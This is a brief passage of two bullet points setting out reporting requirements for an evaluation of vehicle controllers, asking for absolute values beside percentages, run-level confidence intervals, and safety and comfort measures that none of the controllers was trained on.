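- Absolute values next to every percentage, with intervals that treat each run, not each vehicle, as one observation.
- At least one safety measure and one comfort measure that none of the controllers was trained on.
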